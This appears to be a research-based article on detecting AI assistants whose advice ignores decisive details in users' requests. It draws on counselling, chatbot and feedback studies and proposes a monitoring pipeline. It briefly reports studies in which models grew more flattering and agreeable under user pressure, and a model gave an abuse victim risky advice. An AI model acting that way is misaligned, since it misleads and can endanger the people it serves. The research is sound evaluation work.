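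Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained these models on one-sided data, so the figures don't describe any assistant on the market. They also gave the models blunter instructions than a user normally would, telling them to follow a principle without exception. A person asking for advice mentions a fact and expects the adviser to see why it matters.

### Changing one detail

The Reddit comparisons can't show which facts an answer responds to, because two posts by different people differ in dozens of ways. Dierking and colleagues changed one thing at a time, but it was an instruction. A more direct test would change one decisive fact in a request and keep the rest the same. Here is an invented pair:

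- "My boyfriend and I are moving in together and he wants to pool our savings. Last week he showed me that he has no debts. Should I agree?"
- "My boyfriend and I are moving in together and he wants to pool our savings. Last week I found a loan he had secretly taken out in my name. Should I agree?"

A reasonable answer to the first request is yes, perhaps with a limit on the amount. The answer to the second should be no, with advice to check her credit record. If the assistant replied to the second that finding the loan must have been a shock, and then suggested ground rules for the joint account, the reply would pass a matching test because only that request mentions a loan. But the recommendation would be the same as for the first.

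An operator could run the test like this:

1. Ask two people who know the subject to decide separately what each version calls for, and drop any pair on which they disagree.
2. Write a third version with a change that shouldn't matter, such as the boyfriend's job.
3. Send each version 20 times in new conversations, since answers to the same request vary.
4. Reduce each answer to its recommendation, ignoring sympathy and repeated details.
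5. Compare how often each version gets each recommendation.

With invented results, two assistants might compare as follows:

| Answers that advise against pooling savings | Responsive assistant | Uniform assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No debts | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Secret loan | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| No debts, different job | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

If the first two versions are equally common, the input dependence of the recommendation is 0.46 bits for the responsive assistant and 0.01 bits for the uniform one, out of a possible 1 bit. The uniform assistant's rise from two to four could easily be chance. An operator would need many pairs on different subjects to judge an assistant in general.

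For the fourth step, Ariel and Laban (2026) offer a useful technique in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. Their raters mentally delete every sentence that only reassures, then judge whether the rest is a complete answer. If little remains, Ariel and Laban say that comfort has displaced the person's goal.

Researchers wrote 230 requests for advice and tested 18 models on them. In 130 of the requests, a hard constraint, such as a missed eligibility deadline, made the obvious answer wrong. Displacement rates on these ranged from 37.7% for Llama 3 8B to zero for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was 32.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.3% for its successor, GPT-5.4-mini. This is good evidence that newer models can give substantial help when a decisive fact makes the obvious answer wrong, at least when the request is short and built around that fact.

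Some models made the opposite mistake. DeepSeek-V3 never failed on the constraints, but it offered solutions in 22.9% of cases where people wanted only sympathy. An assistant should also adapt its answer to the kind of help a person wants.

Ariel and Laban also ran a smaller experiment that comes close to a changed-detail test. They wrote 40 requests in matched sets of four, each set on one topic, and varied the task's complexity and how strongly the user pressed for approval. Across matched requests, pressure made the models more agreeable without making them drop the practical help. By an AI judge's scores, it raised flattery and undue agreement by 49 to 66 percentage points, but raised displacement by at most 2.5.

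### When the same answer is right

An adviser who has heard only one side of a story has good reason to be cautious. Van Nuenen is critical of the models but acknowledges that commenters don't know what a poster left out and can't tell whether leaving is possible or whether their advice helped. An assistant has the same limits and talks to far more people, so a habit of telling people to leave could do a lot of harm even if it were usually right.

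The forums are not a gold standard either. Voters on r/relationship_advice reward certainty, and van Nuenen chose the forum because its norms are unusually strong. Controlling behaviour was the subject of 28% of the posts on which commenters agreed about leaving, but only 8% of all posts. Commenters may have agreed partly because the story was familiar, and "leave" can be a stock answer too. Kumar and colleagues warn that people sometimes upvote cruelty, and their raters preferred the reassuring model to the ones that imitated top comments.

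Equal treatment can also require equal answers. If two people describe the same symptoms, both should get the same advice about seeing a doctor, even if one writes anxiously and the other makes jokes. An assistant that changed its advice according to the writer's name or spelling would have higher input dependence but be less fair. The third version in the changed-detail test is meant to detect this.

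An assistant can be cautious and treat people equally without ignoring a decisive fact. An adviser who hasn't heard the boyfriend's side can still say, "Don't pool your savings until you know what happened with that loan." Ariel and Laban don't count justified caution as a failure, as long as the reply explains the risk or directs the person to suitable help. In a changed-detail test, that advice should also count as a changed recommendation, even though it doesn't tell her to break up with him.

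## Crisis counsellors who reused their replies

Votes on Reddit show which advice readers liked, but not whether it helped the person who asked. Some crisis text lines ask the people who text them whether the conversation helped. Each counsellor also talks to many people, so researchers can check whether counsellors who send more generic replies get worse results.

Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied a year of messages from a non-profit service that anyone in distress could text for free. The data covered 408 counsellors, 80,885 conversations and 3.2 million messages. After each conversation, the service asked the texter, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" Texters answered after 15,555 conversations, or 19.2%. The researchers counted "better" as a success and "same" or "worse" as a failure.

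The researchers compared counsellors rather than single conversations because even very good counsellors have some conversations that go badly. From the 113 counsellors with more than 15 rated conversations of at least 30 messages, they put the 40 with the highest success rates (66.3–85.5%) in a more successful group and the 40 with the lowest (42.1–58.6%) in a less successful group.

Some counsellors were probably in their group by luck. With 16 ratings, a counsellor who truly helps 60% of texters would score either at least 75% or at most 44% about three times in ten. But this kind of luck tends to hide real differences between groups rather than create false ones.

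### Changing course when a conversation goes badly

To measure adaptation, Althoff and colleagues split each conversation into five equal parts. For each part, they summarised the counsellors' words as a *TF-IDF vector*, a list of word frequencies that gives less weight to words found in most conversations. They made separate vectors for conversations that ended well and those that ended badly, then measured the distance between the two. A large distance means counsellors wrote differently when things were going badly. This is a rough test of input dependence, with the course of the conversation as the input.

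The two groups of counsellors did not differ significantly in the first fifth. After that the distance grew, much more so for the successful group. In Althoff and colleagues' chart, all the distances fall between 0.012 and 0.018, on a scale where 0 means identical word use. They are small partly because pooling many conversations averages out most of what is particular to each.

The last fifth is the least convincing evidence, since a counsellor who writes "I'm glad you feel better" is reporting the outcome. But the gap was already significant in the second fifth. Successful counsellors also have fewer bad conversations, which makes the word list for those conversations noisier and could inflate the distance. That noise should have inflated the distance in the first fifth too, but no clear gap appeared there.

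### Counting similar replies

Measuring how templated a reply is requires comparing replies to similar situations. Althoff and colleagues matched situations using the first long message in which a texter explained the problem. They kept the 4,829 of 12,770 such messages that had at least ten others with similar wording. For each counsellor's reply, they then counted how many other replies had similar wording.

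The more successful counsellors sent replies that were significantly less common. Both groups averaged between 8 and 24 similar replies. The researchers give "How does that make you feel?" as an example of a generic reply. Their example of a tailored reply begins, "Thanks for sharing that with me. That sounds really challenging," and includes a question to Tim, by name, about the effect on his family.

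Because the situations were nearly the same, this measure is closer to per-input diversity than to cross-input diversity. It also pools replies from different counsellors, so a high count may mean that a counsellor kept reusing a message or that they wrote what most of their colleagues would have written.

Reply length may explain part of the result. In these matched situations, the successful counsellors' replies were about a third longer, and short replies have fewer words in which to differ from one another. Althoff and colleagues do not report adjusting for length.

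The same comparison turned up several other differences, all statistically significant:

| Replies to similar opening explanations | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Similarity in wording to the texter's message | 11.9% | 14.8% |
| Check understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Ask about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
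| Thank the texter for opening up | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Use hedges such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |

So the better counsellors used several stock formulas more often, even though their replies as a whole were less common. The reply to Tim shows how both can be true, since its first two sentences could go to almost anybody. A monitor that counted only stock phrases would have flagged the better counsellors.

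The similarity row shows that the less successful counsellors repeated more of the texter's own words, so a test that matched replies to requests by shared vocabulary might have rated them higher than the more successful ones.

Less successful counsellors used common replies more often, but these replies were no more frequent in conversations that ended badly than in those that ended well. If generic wording itself caused conversations to fail, one would expect more of it in the failures, although a small effect could have gone undetected.

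The outcome of a single conversation was hard to predict. Given the first 80% of two conversations, one successful and one not, a model using the counsellor's hedges, check questions, tone, pace and similar features picked the successful one 60.6% of the time. Adding the counsellor's words raised this to 65.2%, and adding the texter's words as well raised it to 70.8%.

### Easier conversations, or better counsellors?

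Nobody assigned counsellors to send generic or tailored replies, so the two groups may have had different kinds of texters. Althoff and colleagues checked for the most obvious differences. Both groups took the conversation at the top of the queue about 60% of the time, worked similar shifts and handled about two conversations at once. Texters also brought both groups similar issues. Depression was the main issue in 19.9% of the successful group's conversations and 20.8% of the other group's, and suicide in 6.1% and 5.6%.

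Based on the reported success rates for the nine most common issues, the successful group's mix of issues would raise its success rate by less than half a percentage point. The actual gap between the groups was about 25 points.

The texters may still have differed in ways that a label such as "depression" doesn't capture. Texters' opening explanations to the successful group averaged 12.1 words, against 10.7 for the other group, and longer explanations were associated with better outcomes. Althoff and colleagues accept that the assignment of texters to counsellors wasn't perfectly random.

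The study didn't isolate the effect of generic replies from other differences between counsellors. The successful counsellors also wrote more, moved on to solving the problem sooner and seem to have filled in their reports more carefully. Generic replies may be a symptom of low effort, in which case varying the wording would not help anybody. A symptom is still useful for monitoring, but an assistant doesn't get tired or careless, so its generic replies need not have the same cause.

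The survey is another weak point, as four in five conversations have no rating. Althoff and colleagues acknowledge a potential selection bias but don't test for it. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, ran a partial check at Crisis Text Line, a text counselling service where 29% of conversations received a rating. Counsellors who were rated more often did not get noticeably better ratings (a rank correlation of 0.02). This gives some support to comparisons between counsellors, but it doesn't show how the texters who left no rating felt.

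Finally, the count of similar replies treats wording as templated even when a crisis service needs it to be fixed, such as a question about suicide that every counsellor should ask. The resulting error is probably limited, because the measure covers one early reply and leaves out greetings and goodbyes.

### Variety across one counsellor's conversations

A later study, *Finding Your Voice* (Zhang, Filbin and colleagues, 2019), measured how much each counsellor's language varied between conversations. It followed 3,475 Crisis Text Line counsellors through at least 120 conversations each. For a given period, it built a simple model of a counsellor's word frequencies from half of the conversations, then measured how badly the model predicted the other half. Every sample had the same number of words, which removed most of the distortion from length.

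Among experienced counsellors, texters rated the third with the most varied replies helpful 89% of the time and the third with the least varied replies helpful 86% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small. An operator would need about 1,900 ratings of each of two assistants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size between them.

The researchers measured variety in conversations 40 to 80 and ratings in conversations 80 to 120, because texters with simple problems might both allow more varied conversation and give better ratings. The difference held, so variety gave some indication of how a counsellor would do with other texters.

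This score uses only the counsellor's words, so it can't prove that they responded to the texter, but two details suggest that they did. As counsellors gained experience, their replies became more varied in the middle of the conversation, where they discuss the texter's problem. Variety did not rise in greetings and fell slightly in goodbyes. Experienced counsellors also used more specific words such as "therapist" and "meditation". A monitor that scored whole conversations would mix the useful variety with the routine greetings and goodbyes.

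The 2020 study did more to separate the effect of counsellors from that of their circumstances. Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour in half of a counsellor's conversations and ratings in the other half. They compared only counsellors on the same shift, because the service assigned texters within a shift more or less at random. Some familiar correlations shrank or disappeared. Cheerful wording, for example, mostly reflected texters who were easier to help. Longer messages and echoing the texter's words were still associated with better ratings.

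The finding on echoing seems to contradict the table above, but the earlier figure covers a single early reply, the later one averages over every message, and the surveys asked different questions. Repeating someone's words may feel mechanical at the start of a conversation but show attention when it continues throughout. Neither study tested that explanation.

The 2020 study also didn't examine how common a counsellor's replies were, so the finding about templates still rests on the weaker comparison.

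Evidence from outside counselling services is similar. In *Causal Factors of Effective Psychosocial Outcomes in Online Mental Health Communities*, Saha and Sharma (2020) analysed over 300,000 posts by about 39,000 people on TalkLife, a peer-support site. They found that diverse and adaptable replies contributed to better outcomes, while the number and speed of replies did not. Despite the word "causal" in its title, the study is observational and adjusts only for what the researchers could observe. Young adults with suicidal thoughts interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* said they disliked replies that felt robotic, but interviews can't show whether tailored replies would have helped them more.

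### What happened when researchers assigned the wording

Scripts have done better in experiments. The smallest piece of evidence is *Effectiveness of conversational script optimization by intelligent consultation robots*, which compared successive versions of the script used by a vaccination clinic's telephone robot. The first version drew one satisfied and four dissatisfied comments in 216 calls. The last, which was short and clear, drew seven satisfied comments and no dissatisfied ones in 345 calls. Only 12 callers gave a clear opinion, and both versions were scripts, so this shows at most that a good script works better than a bad one.

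One study found that patients were more satisfied when medical students used certain set elements, such as addressing the patient by name, but this correlation may not be causal. *Effect of an Educational Intervention on Medical Student Scripting and Patient Satisfaction* reports a randomised trial in which training students to use these elements did not raise satisfaction. However, the untrained students already used them often, so the trial had little room to find a benefit.

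In the most informative experiment, *Benefits of individualized feedback in internet-based interventions for depression*, Zagorscak, Heinrich and colleagues (2018) gave 1,089 people in Germany with mild to moderate depression the same six-week online course. After each module, a random half received standard automated feedback, and the other half received feedback that a psychologist had adapted to them.

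Both groups improved a great deal. On one depression questionnaire, people improved by 1.53 standard deviations with individual feedback and 1.37 with standard feedback, and on another by 1.20 and 1.04. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant at the end of the course or 3, 6 and 12 months later. In *How individuals change during internet-based interventions for depression*, Zagorscak, Heinrich and colleagues (2019) found the same two patterns of improvement in both groups. About 62% of people began to improve at once, with a third of that improvement coming before the first module, and the rest improved later and by less.

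This trial is much stronger evidence about cause than any of the crisis-line studies, but it tested standard comments on a structured exercise, a milder kind of sameness than stock replies to people in crisis. The individual feedback was also partly standardised. People in both groups worked on their own thoughts and daily plans, and could contact someone if they needed help. The trial excluded anyone at risk of suicide.

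The one clear difference was that more people dropped out with standard feedback (25.8%) than with individual feedback (17.3%), or about one extra dropout for every 12 people. An operator who judged an assistant only by the people who stayed to the end could miss this difference.

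## How chatbot users react to answers that ignore their details

In the German depression trial, people who got standard feedback improved about as much as those who got individual feedback, but more of them dropped out. Companies that run chatbots can collect the same two kinds of evidence by asking users to rate answers and logging what they do next. If those reactions were reliable, an operator could use them to check whether an alert about near-identical replies pointed to a real problem, since thousands of such replies would matter less if they left customers satisfied.

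The trouble is that each user sees only their own conversation. Here is what a customer with a missing parcel could notice:

| Fault | Can the customer notice it? | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The reply asks for a tracking number they have already given | Yes | Give it again, or complain |
| The reply would suit any complaint | Often | Ask again, or leave |
| The assistant repeats itself within the conversation | Yes | Complain, or ask for a person |
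| Thousands of other customers got the same reply | No | None |
| The advice would have been the same whatever they wrote | No | None, or even thanks |

People who send an assistant many different requests can sometimes notice that its replies are too similar, as Google's staff did when Smart Reply kept suggesting "I love you". A shop's customers seldom write to its assistant often enough to notice this.

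### Sensible but not specific

Google's researchers wanted a rating method for their research chatbot, Meena, that wouldn't give vague replies high scores. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is a specific reply to "I love tennis", while "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other remarks.

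"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" uses GenericBot to show why it isn't enough for a chatbot's replies to make sense. GenericBot answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Five crowd workers judged each reply that GenericBot, Microsoft's DialoGPT and people gave to 1,477 short conversations.

| | Sensible | Specific | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
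| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

GenericBot's replies depend only on whether the user asked a question, so they carry at most 1 bit of information about the input. An operator who asked raters only whether the replies made sense would still have preferred it to DialoGPT. Always replying "We're looking into it" would probably do even better, since it makes sense after almost any complaint.

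To judge whether a reply is specific, raters have to imagine other conversations in which it would fit. They find this harder than judging whether the reply makes sense. They agreed on specificity 66% of the time and on sense 76% of the time. After correction for chance agreement, the scores were 0.30 for specificity and 0.42 for sense, where 1 is perfect agreement.

People's own replies were also generic 31% of the time. Some generic replies are normal, so an operator should look for a rate well above the usual one.

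### Repetition, rare words and staying on the subject

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, tested which faults people object to most. They made 28 versions of a small chatbot by adjusting how often it repeated itself, how rare its words were, how closely its replies related to the user's last message and how many questions it asked. More than 100 crowd workers rated each version after a six-turn chat. The table gives some of the scores, which are on a scale of 1 to 4 and have margins of about 0.1.

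| Version | Enjoyable to talk to | Listens | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.29 | 2.47 | 3.35 |
| Less repetition | 2.82 | 3.10 | 3.58 |
| Less repetition, rarer words | 2.96 | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| Strictest limits on repetition | 2.97 | 3.21 | 3.70 |
| Strictest limits, replies closer to the user's message | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.41 |
| Strictest limits, replies further from the user's message | 2.45 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
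| A person | 3.04 | 3.32 | 3.68 |

Repetition mattered most. In the original version, 47% of the chatbot's word pairs had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 5% for people. Cutting that share to below 1% raised enjoyment by half a point. Raters could object to this repetition because they saw it over six turns, but they could not have known whether the chatbot was also saying the same things to everyone else.

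Using rarer words had a smaller effect on the ratings, raising the score for how interesting the conversation was by only 0.10 points. But when See and colleagues showed people two conversations side by side and asked which chatbot was more interesting, 75.5% chose the one with rarer words. A version with even rarer words won 84.1% of its comparisons. People can clearly prefer a less generic chatbot and still give a generic one a decent score when it's the only one they have used. Customers usually use only one assistant, so their ratings are likely to understate how much they would prefer a better one.

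A reply can contain rare words without responding to the user, though, and direct attempts to make replies more relevant failed. After reading 100 examples, See and colleagues judged one version of the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, but crowd workers rated it a slightly worse listener. See and colleagues suspect that, compared with themselves, the workers were less tolerant of slight nonsense and more tolerant of "generic unrelated utterances".

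People do seem to mind when a chatbot is plainly off the subject. The version whose replies steered away from the user's message lost about half a point for listening, though its replies also made less sense, which may explain part of the drop.

People may overlook a chatbot's repetitive habit even within one conversation. One version asked a question in 99.5% of its messages, but only 11.9% of the workers who tried it said it asked too many.

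### Repeating the customer's own words

Communication researchers call a reply *contingent* if it builds on what the other person has said. Go and Sundar (2019), in *Humanizing chatbots*, studied whether contingency makes a chat agent seem more human. In their experiment, 141 people used a shopping site's chat agent to help choose a digital camera. Go and Sundar varied how humanlike the agent looked, whether they introduced it as a chatbot or a person, and how contingent its replies were. This made eight groups of about 18 people, a small number for detecting how the three features interact.

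According to Penn State, Sundar's university, people were disappointed when a chatbot with a human avatar gave unresponsive replies. They reacted better to an unresponsive chatbot with no humanlike features. An operator who gives an assistant a human avatar might therefore get more complaints about the same replies.

Technology Networks' *Chatbots need more chat before they become human like* reports that the responsive agent differed from the unresponsive one only in repeating part of what the user had written. A person typed the replies in every case. Tsai and Chuan (2024) note that Go and Sundar characterise human communication mainly through contingency, which leaves out other conversational cues.

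Users may not notice a stock reply if it repeats their details. A shop's assistant could insert "your missing parcel" into an apology it sends to everybody, and the customer might feel heard even though the assistant offers the same help for every problem. The crisis-line studies also gave mixed results on whether repeating someone's words is linked to better outcomes.

A site can also seem more responsive without giving better answers. *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human Computer Interaction* reports an experiment in which 110 people each used one of five versions of a film search site. Showing people their interaction history made the site seem more responsive, while a chat function made no appreciable difference.

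Users' expectations may also matter. Lew and Walther (2023) designed an experiment around two rival accounts of how people judge a chat agent. The first holds that the message itself determines the judgement, while the second gives more weight to whether people expected the message. If the second account is right, someone used to canned replies from shops might hardly react to another one.

### What people do after a poor answer

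Few people press the feedback buttons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference (2026)* cites an estimate that 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reading Between the Lines (2025)* found ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations in a chat tool for software developers.

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for less direct signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a mainstream Chinese AI assistant. Simple rules picked out candidates, and a language model then checked them.

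| What the user did | How the rules found it | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the request | Very similar wording to the previous message | 10,337 |
| Rephrased the request | Similar wording to the previous message | 4,773 |
| Skimmed the answer | Wrote again too soon to have read it | 756 |
| Complained | Set phrases | 199 |
| Dismissed the answer | Set phrases | 187 |
| Clicked "dislike" | Button | 65 |

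An answer counted as skimmed if the user sent a new message within both 30 seconds and 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. For a 100-character answer, the limit was 15 seconds.

There were about 76 repeated or rephrased requests for every complaint. Some of these requests may not be signs of trouble, because people also repeat a request when they liked the answer and want another, such as a second joke.

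In a sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. There is no matching figure for good replies, so this doesn't show that the poor replies drove people away. When Hong and colleagues had 26 language models write new replies to complaints, nearly 46% of the replies relied mainly on an apology and under 4% went straight to a correction. A user who complains about a stock answer may therefore get a stock apology rather than a correction.

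Researchers who study the same collection of conversations disagree about how often users show dissatisfaction. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17% contained negative feedback, 1% contained praise and 82% were neutral. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations closely and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages, though praise was again rare.

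The gap comes partly from how the studies defined feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi counted "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" because it implies that the first answer fell short, while Peng and colleagues counted only explicit feedback. Both definitions are reasonable, but an operator can't tell whether a dissatisfaction rate is high or low without a normal rate measured the same way.

Praise is also weak evidence that an answer was good. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Peng and colleagues found that some users objected to correct refusals.

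### Failures that nobody mentions

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations. It found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

One of the most common types was the *silent mismatch*, in which the chatbot pursues a different goal from the user's but gives an answer plausible enough that nobody mentions the problem. An answer that ignores the user's details is very similar. Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, and visible failures with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

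The 79% figure probably overstates how often people stay silent about a bad answer, and it depends on how an AI model classified failures. The most common type was the *walkaway*, in which the user leaves abruptly, and 63% of the conversations had only one message from the user. Someone who got what they needed would also leave after one message. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

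Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the old one-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is little evidence of how users react, because no WildChat user saw the new answers or could have complained about them.

How often people speak up also depends on how skilled they are at using AI. *A paradox of AI fluency (2026)* reports that 85.6% of failures among the least skilled users were invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of trouble, compared with 22.1% among the highly skilled. If an assistant's audience changed from the first group to the second, visible failures would increase more than fivefold, from 144 to 779 per 1,000 failures, even if the assistant failed just as often.

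It's safer to ask users what they wanted and whether they got it. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) did this in *MonitrLLM* with 26 college students who used ChatGPT for two weeks. For each conversation they submitted, the students gave a rating, their purpose and a note on how it went. Of the 194 conversations the researchers could analyse, 45 had failed by the students' own accounts, although the average rating was 4.19 out of 5. Only 12 conversations got a 1 or 2, so at least 33 of the failures got a 3 or higher. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower.

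The most common failure, in 15 of the 45 cases, was that ChatGPT misinterpreted the request. Conversations with a follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without one. An operator who treated every follow-up as a warning would catch about 36 of the 45 failures but also flag about 83 conversations that had gone well. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding (2025)* similarly links long conversations about code to first answers that missed the user's need.

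Users may also stop replying because they have run out of patience. After a long coding session, one student wrote, "I felt like it was too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped."

### Predicting dissatisfaction from the next message

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program can detect from a user's next message that they disliked the last answer. The study used 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after a marked answer.

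Each method's score is its average precision, roughly the share of its flags that are correct, averaged over settings from strict to lenient. Random flagging would score 17.8%. The best methods scored about 33%, so around two-thirds of their flags were wrong.

The user's reaction sometimes added very little. A small language model scored 33.1% when it read only the user's message and 32.0% when it read only ChatGPT's answer. GPT-5.1, which had no special training for the task, gained more from the reaction, scoring 25.9% with the user's message and 20.3% with the answer. Each test used about 250 messages, so differences of a few points may be luck.

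For some methods, a change in how someone writes revealed more than the latest message alone. For example, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, got one, and replied with the single word "SHORTER". One method that looked for unusual messages scored 20.0% when given only the latest message and 32.8% when also given the previous one. But people also change the subject when nothing is wrong. When a programmer moved on to a new piece of code, GPT-5.1 misclassified the change as dissatisfaction.

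Language models that judge answers have a different weakness. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 1,000 answers that users had reacted to well and 1,000 that they had reacted to badly, and all 26 were too generous. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good answers but only 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6% of the bad ones. Many of the bad answers were wordy or insensitive rather than incorrect, which may be why the models missed them.

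A model that Hong and colleagues trained on about 17,000 real user reactions did better, correctly identifying 82.1% of the good answers and 72.4% of the bad ones. It is still too inaccurate to judge individual answers. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were bad, it would catch about 36 of them and wrongly flag about 170 good ones.

*TRACE (2026)*, a system that monitors AI agents, scores each sign of dissatisfaction by multiplying its confidence in that sign by a weight of 1 for explicit signs and 0.8 or 0.5 for inferred ones. It investigates a session if the highest score is at least 0.7 or if any sign is explicit. Three weak signs together therefore count no more than one. The system also treats an abrupt end to a session as an explicit sign, which would be risky in a shop, where a customer with a good answer has no reason to stay.

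### Why people accept generic answers

A student in Ojewale and colleagues' study called ChatGPT's brainstorming "really generic", but thought this was unavoidable and even preferable, because ChatGPT had so little information about the person asking. This view is reasonable, since someone who gives an assistant few details can't expect a very specific answer, and an answer that assumed more details would be worse.

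Generic replies can also be pleasant. XiaoIce is a Mandarin-language chatbot reportedly designed to keep people engaged over the long term. In Adiwardana and colleagues' tests, crowd workers rated only 17% of its replies specific, yet the volunteers who chatted with it said it showed empathy and personality. The tests may have been unfair because many volunteers shared one account, which interferes with the profile XiaoIce builds of each user.

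Users may be more likely to approve of the least specific parts of a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel (2026)*, which describes how a company improved its chat characters in live use, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. They tended not to give one to early clarifying questions, although such questions help an assistant respond to someone's particular problem. A model trained to earn approval could therefore learn to ask fewer questions and say warmer goodbyes.

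Side-by-side comparisons don't reveal sameness across requests, because raters usually see two answers to one request. Raters also tend to favour typical text, as the research on preference tuning found. Suppose 1,000 people each judge a different complaint, choosing between the same polished stock reply and a clumsy reply specific to that complaint. The stock reply could win 600 of the comparisons without anyone noticing that all 600 winning answers were identical.

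People find more fault when asked to look for it. For *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups on vaccines, opioid use disorder and partner violence. The participants were ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, many with personal experience of the problem. They watched ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview answer health questions, then discussed the answers. They objected to oversimplified answers that ignored a person's history, and to a standardised, formal style that could sound unsympathetic.

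GPT-4.1-nano suggested discussing boundaries to the woman whose husband timed her trips to the grocery store. One professional warned that telling an abusive partner about plans to set boundaries can provoke more abuse. The model's answer would read well to most people, and the person who received it might not realize it was dangerous.

The focus group participants could probably detect more than most users would. Zhou and colleagues began by explaining to them that language models can be inaccurate, and the participants then had about an hour to learn from other people's comments. Someone using a chatbot alone doesn't get that explanation or hear those comments.

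### Checking an alarm against users' reactions

If a shop's monitor finds 5,000 near-duplicate replies to complaints that appear different, the operator could compare what customers did after those replies with what they did after other replies to similar complaints.

Rephrased requests are a noisier sign than dislikes, but they would be more practical for detecting a bad stock reply. If 20% of customers normally rephrase their request and a bad stock reply raises this to 30%, the operator would need about 290 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If dislikes rose by the same proportion, from 0.16% to 0.24%, it would need about 49,000 in each group. Some people will rephrase for harmless reasons, but this matters less if it happens equally often in both groups.

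However, the groups might differ in other ways. Customers with difficult problems, for example, may be more likely both to get a stock reply and to be annoyed. *RAW (2026)* proposes a way to address this problem for refusals. Language models' outputs are partly random, so a model may refuse one request and answer a very similar one. The method uses embeddings and a risk score to account for differences between requests, then estimates how much a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message.

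An operator could try the same with stock and specific replies, comparing how often customers rephrase their message after each. The method would fail in the worst case, where the assistant gives every customer with a missing parcel the stock reply, because there would be no specific replies to compare it with.

A clear rise in rephrasing after the flagged replies would be good evidence that the sameness is harmful, but harmful replies won't always cause one. A customer who reads "we're looking into it" has no reason to object until several days pass with no result, and may then phone the shop instead of returning to the chat. So the operator should also check whether the customer made contact again within, say, a week.

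Users can also complain when an assistant is working correctly. If the website is down, an assistant may correctly tell everyone the same thing and still get hundreds of angry replies, because customers are annoyed about the website. Users can also notice that something is wrong without identifying the fault. They told OpenAI that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, but the company counted the model's mentions of goblins only after an employee suggested it.

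Average satisfaction is the weakest check, because students rated ChatGPT 4.19 out of 5 even though nearly a quarter of their conversations failed. An operator would learn more by showing outside raters a sample of the flagged replies with their requests and asking, as Adiwardana and colleagues did, whether each reply is specific to its context. Those raters could recognise a reply that would suit any complaint, whether or not the customer had objected to it. They would probably still miss advice that repeats the customer's details but recommends the same thing to everyone.

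## A worked design for monitoring a live assistant

Customers' reactions come late and miss many failures, so an operator also needs a check that compares replies with the requests that led to them. For a shop whose assistant sends a million replies a month, the check could work like this:

1. Collect each reply together with its request.
2. Group the pairs by task, such as refunds or deliveries.
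3. Remove wording that every reply has to contain.
4. Find near-duplicate replies.
5. Keep the groups of near-duplicates whose requests differ.
6. Run a matching test on those replies.
7. Shuffle the replies among the requests and repeat the test, to see what score a reply gets by luck.
8. Have a person read examples from whatever remains.

Most of these steps are in use separately, often for cleaning training data. The whole sequence is a proposal.

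### Collecting and cleaning the pairs

The monitor should take the request from the page where the customer typed it, not from the model's log. If a fault deletes the message on its way to the model, the log will show an empty request followed by "How can I help?", which is a sensible reply to an empty request. The monitor should also record the model version, the system prompt version, and whether the reply came from a cache.

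Sampling saves money at the later steps but makes duplicates harder to find. If 1,000 customers get the same stock reply, a 1% sample will contain about ten copies, which is plenty to reveal the repetition. But if 50 stock replies go to 20 customers each, the sample has less than a 2% chance of containing two copies of any given reply. So the cheap search for duplicates should cover every reply, and only the expensive checks should use a sample.

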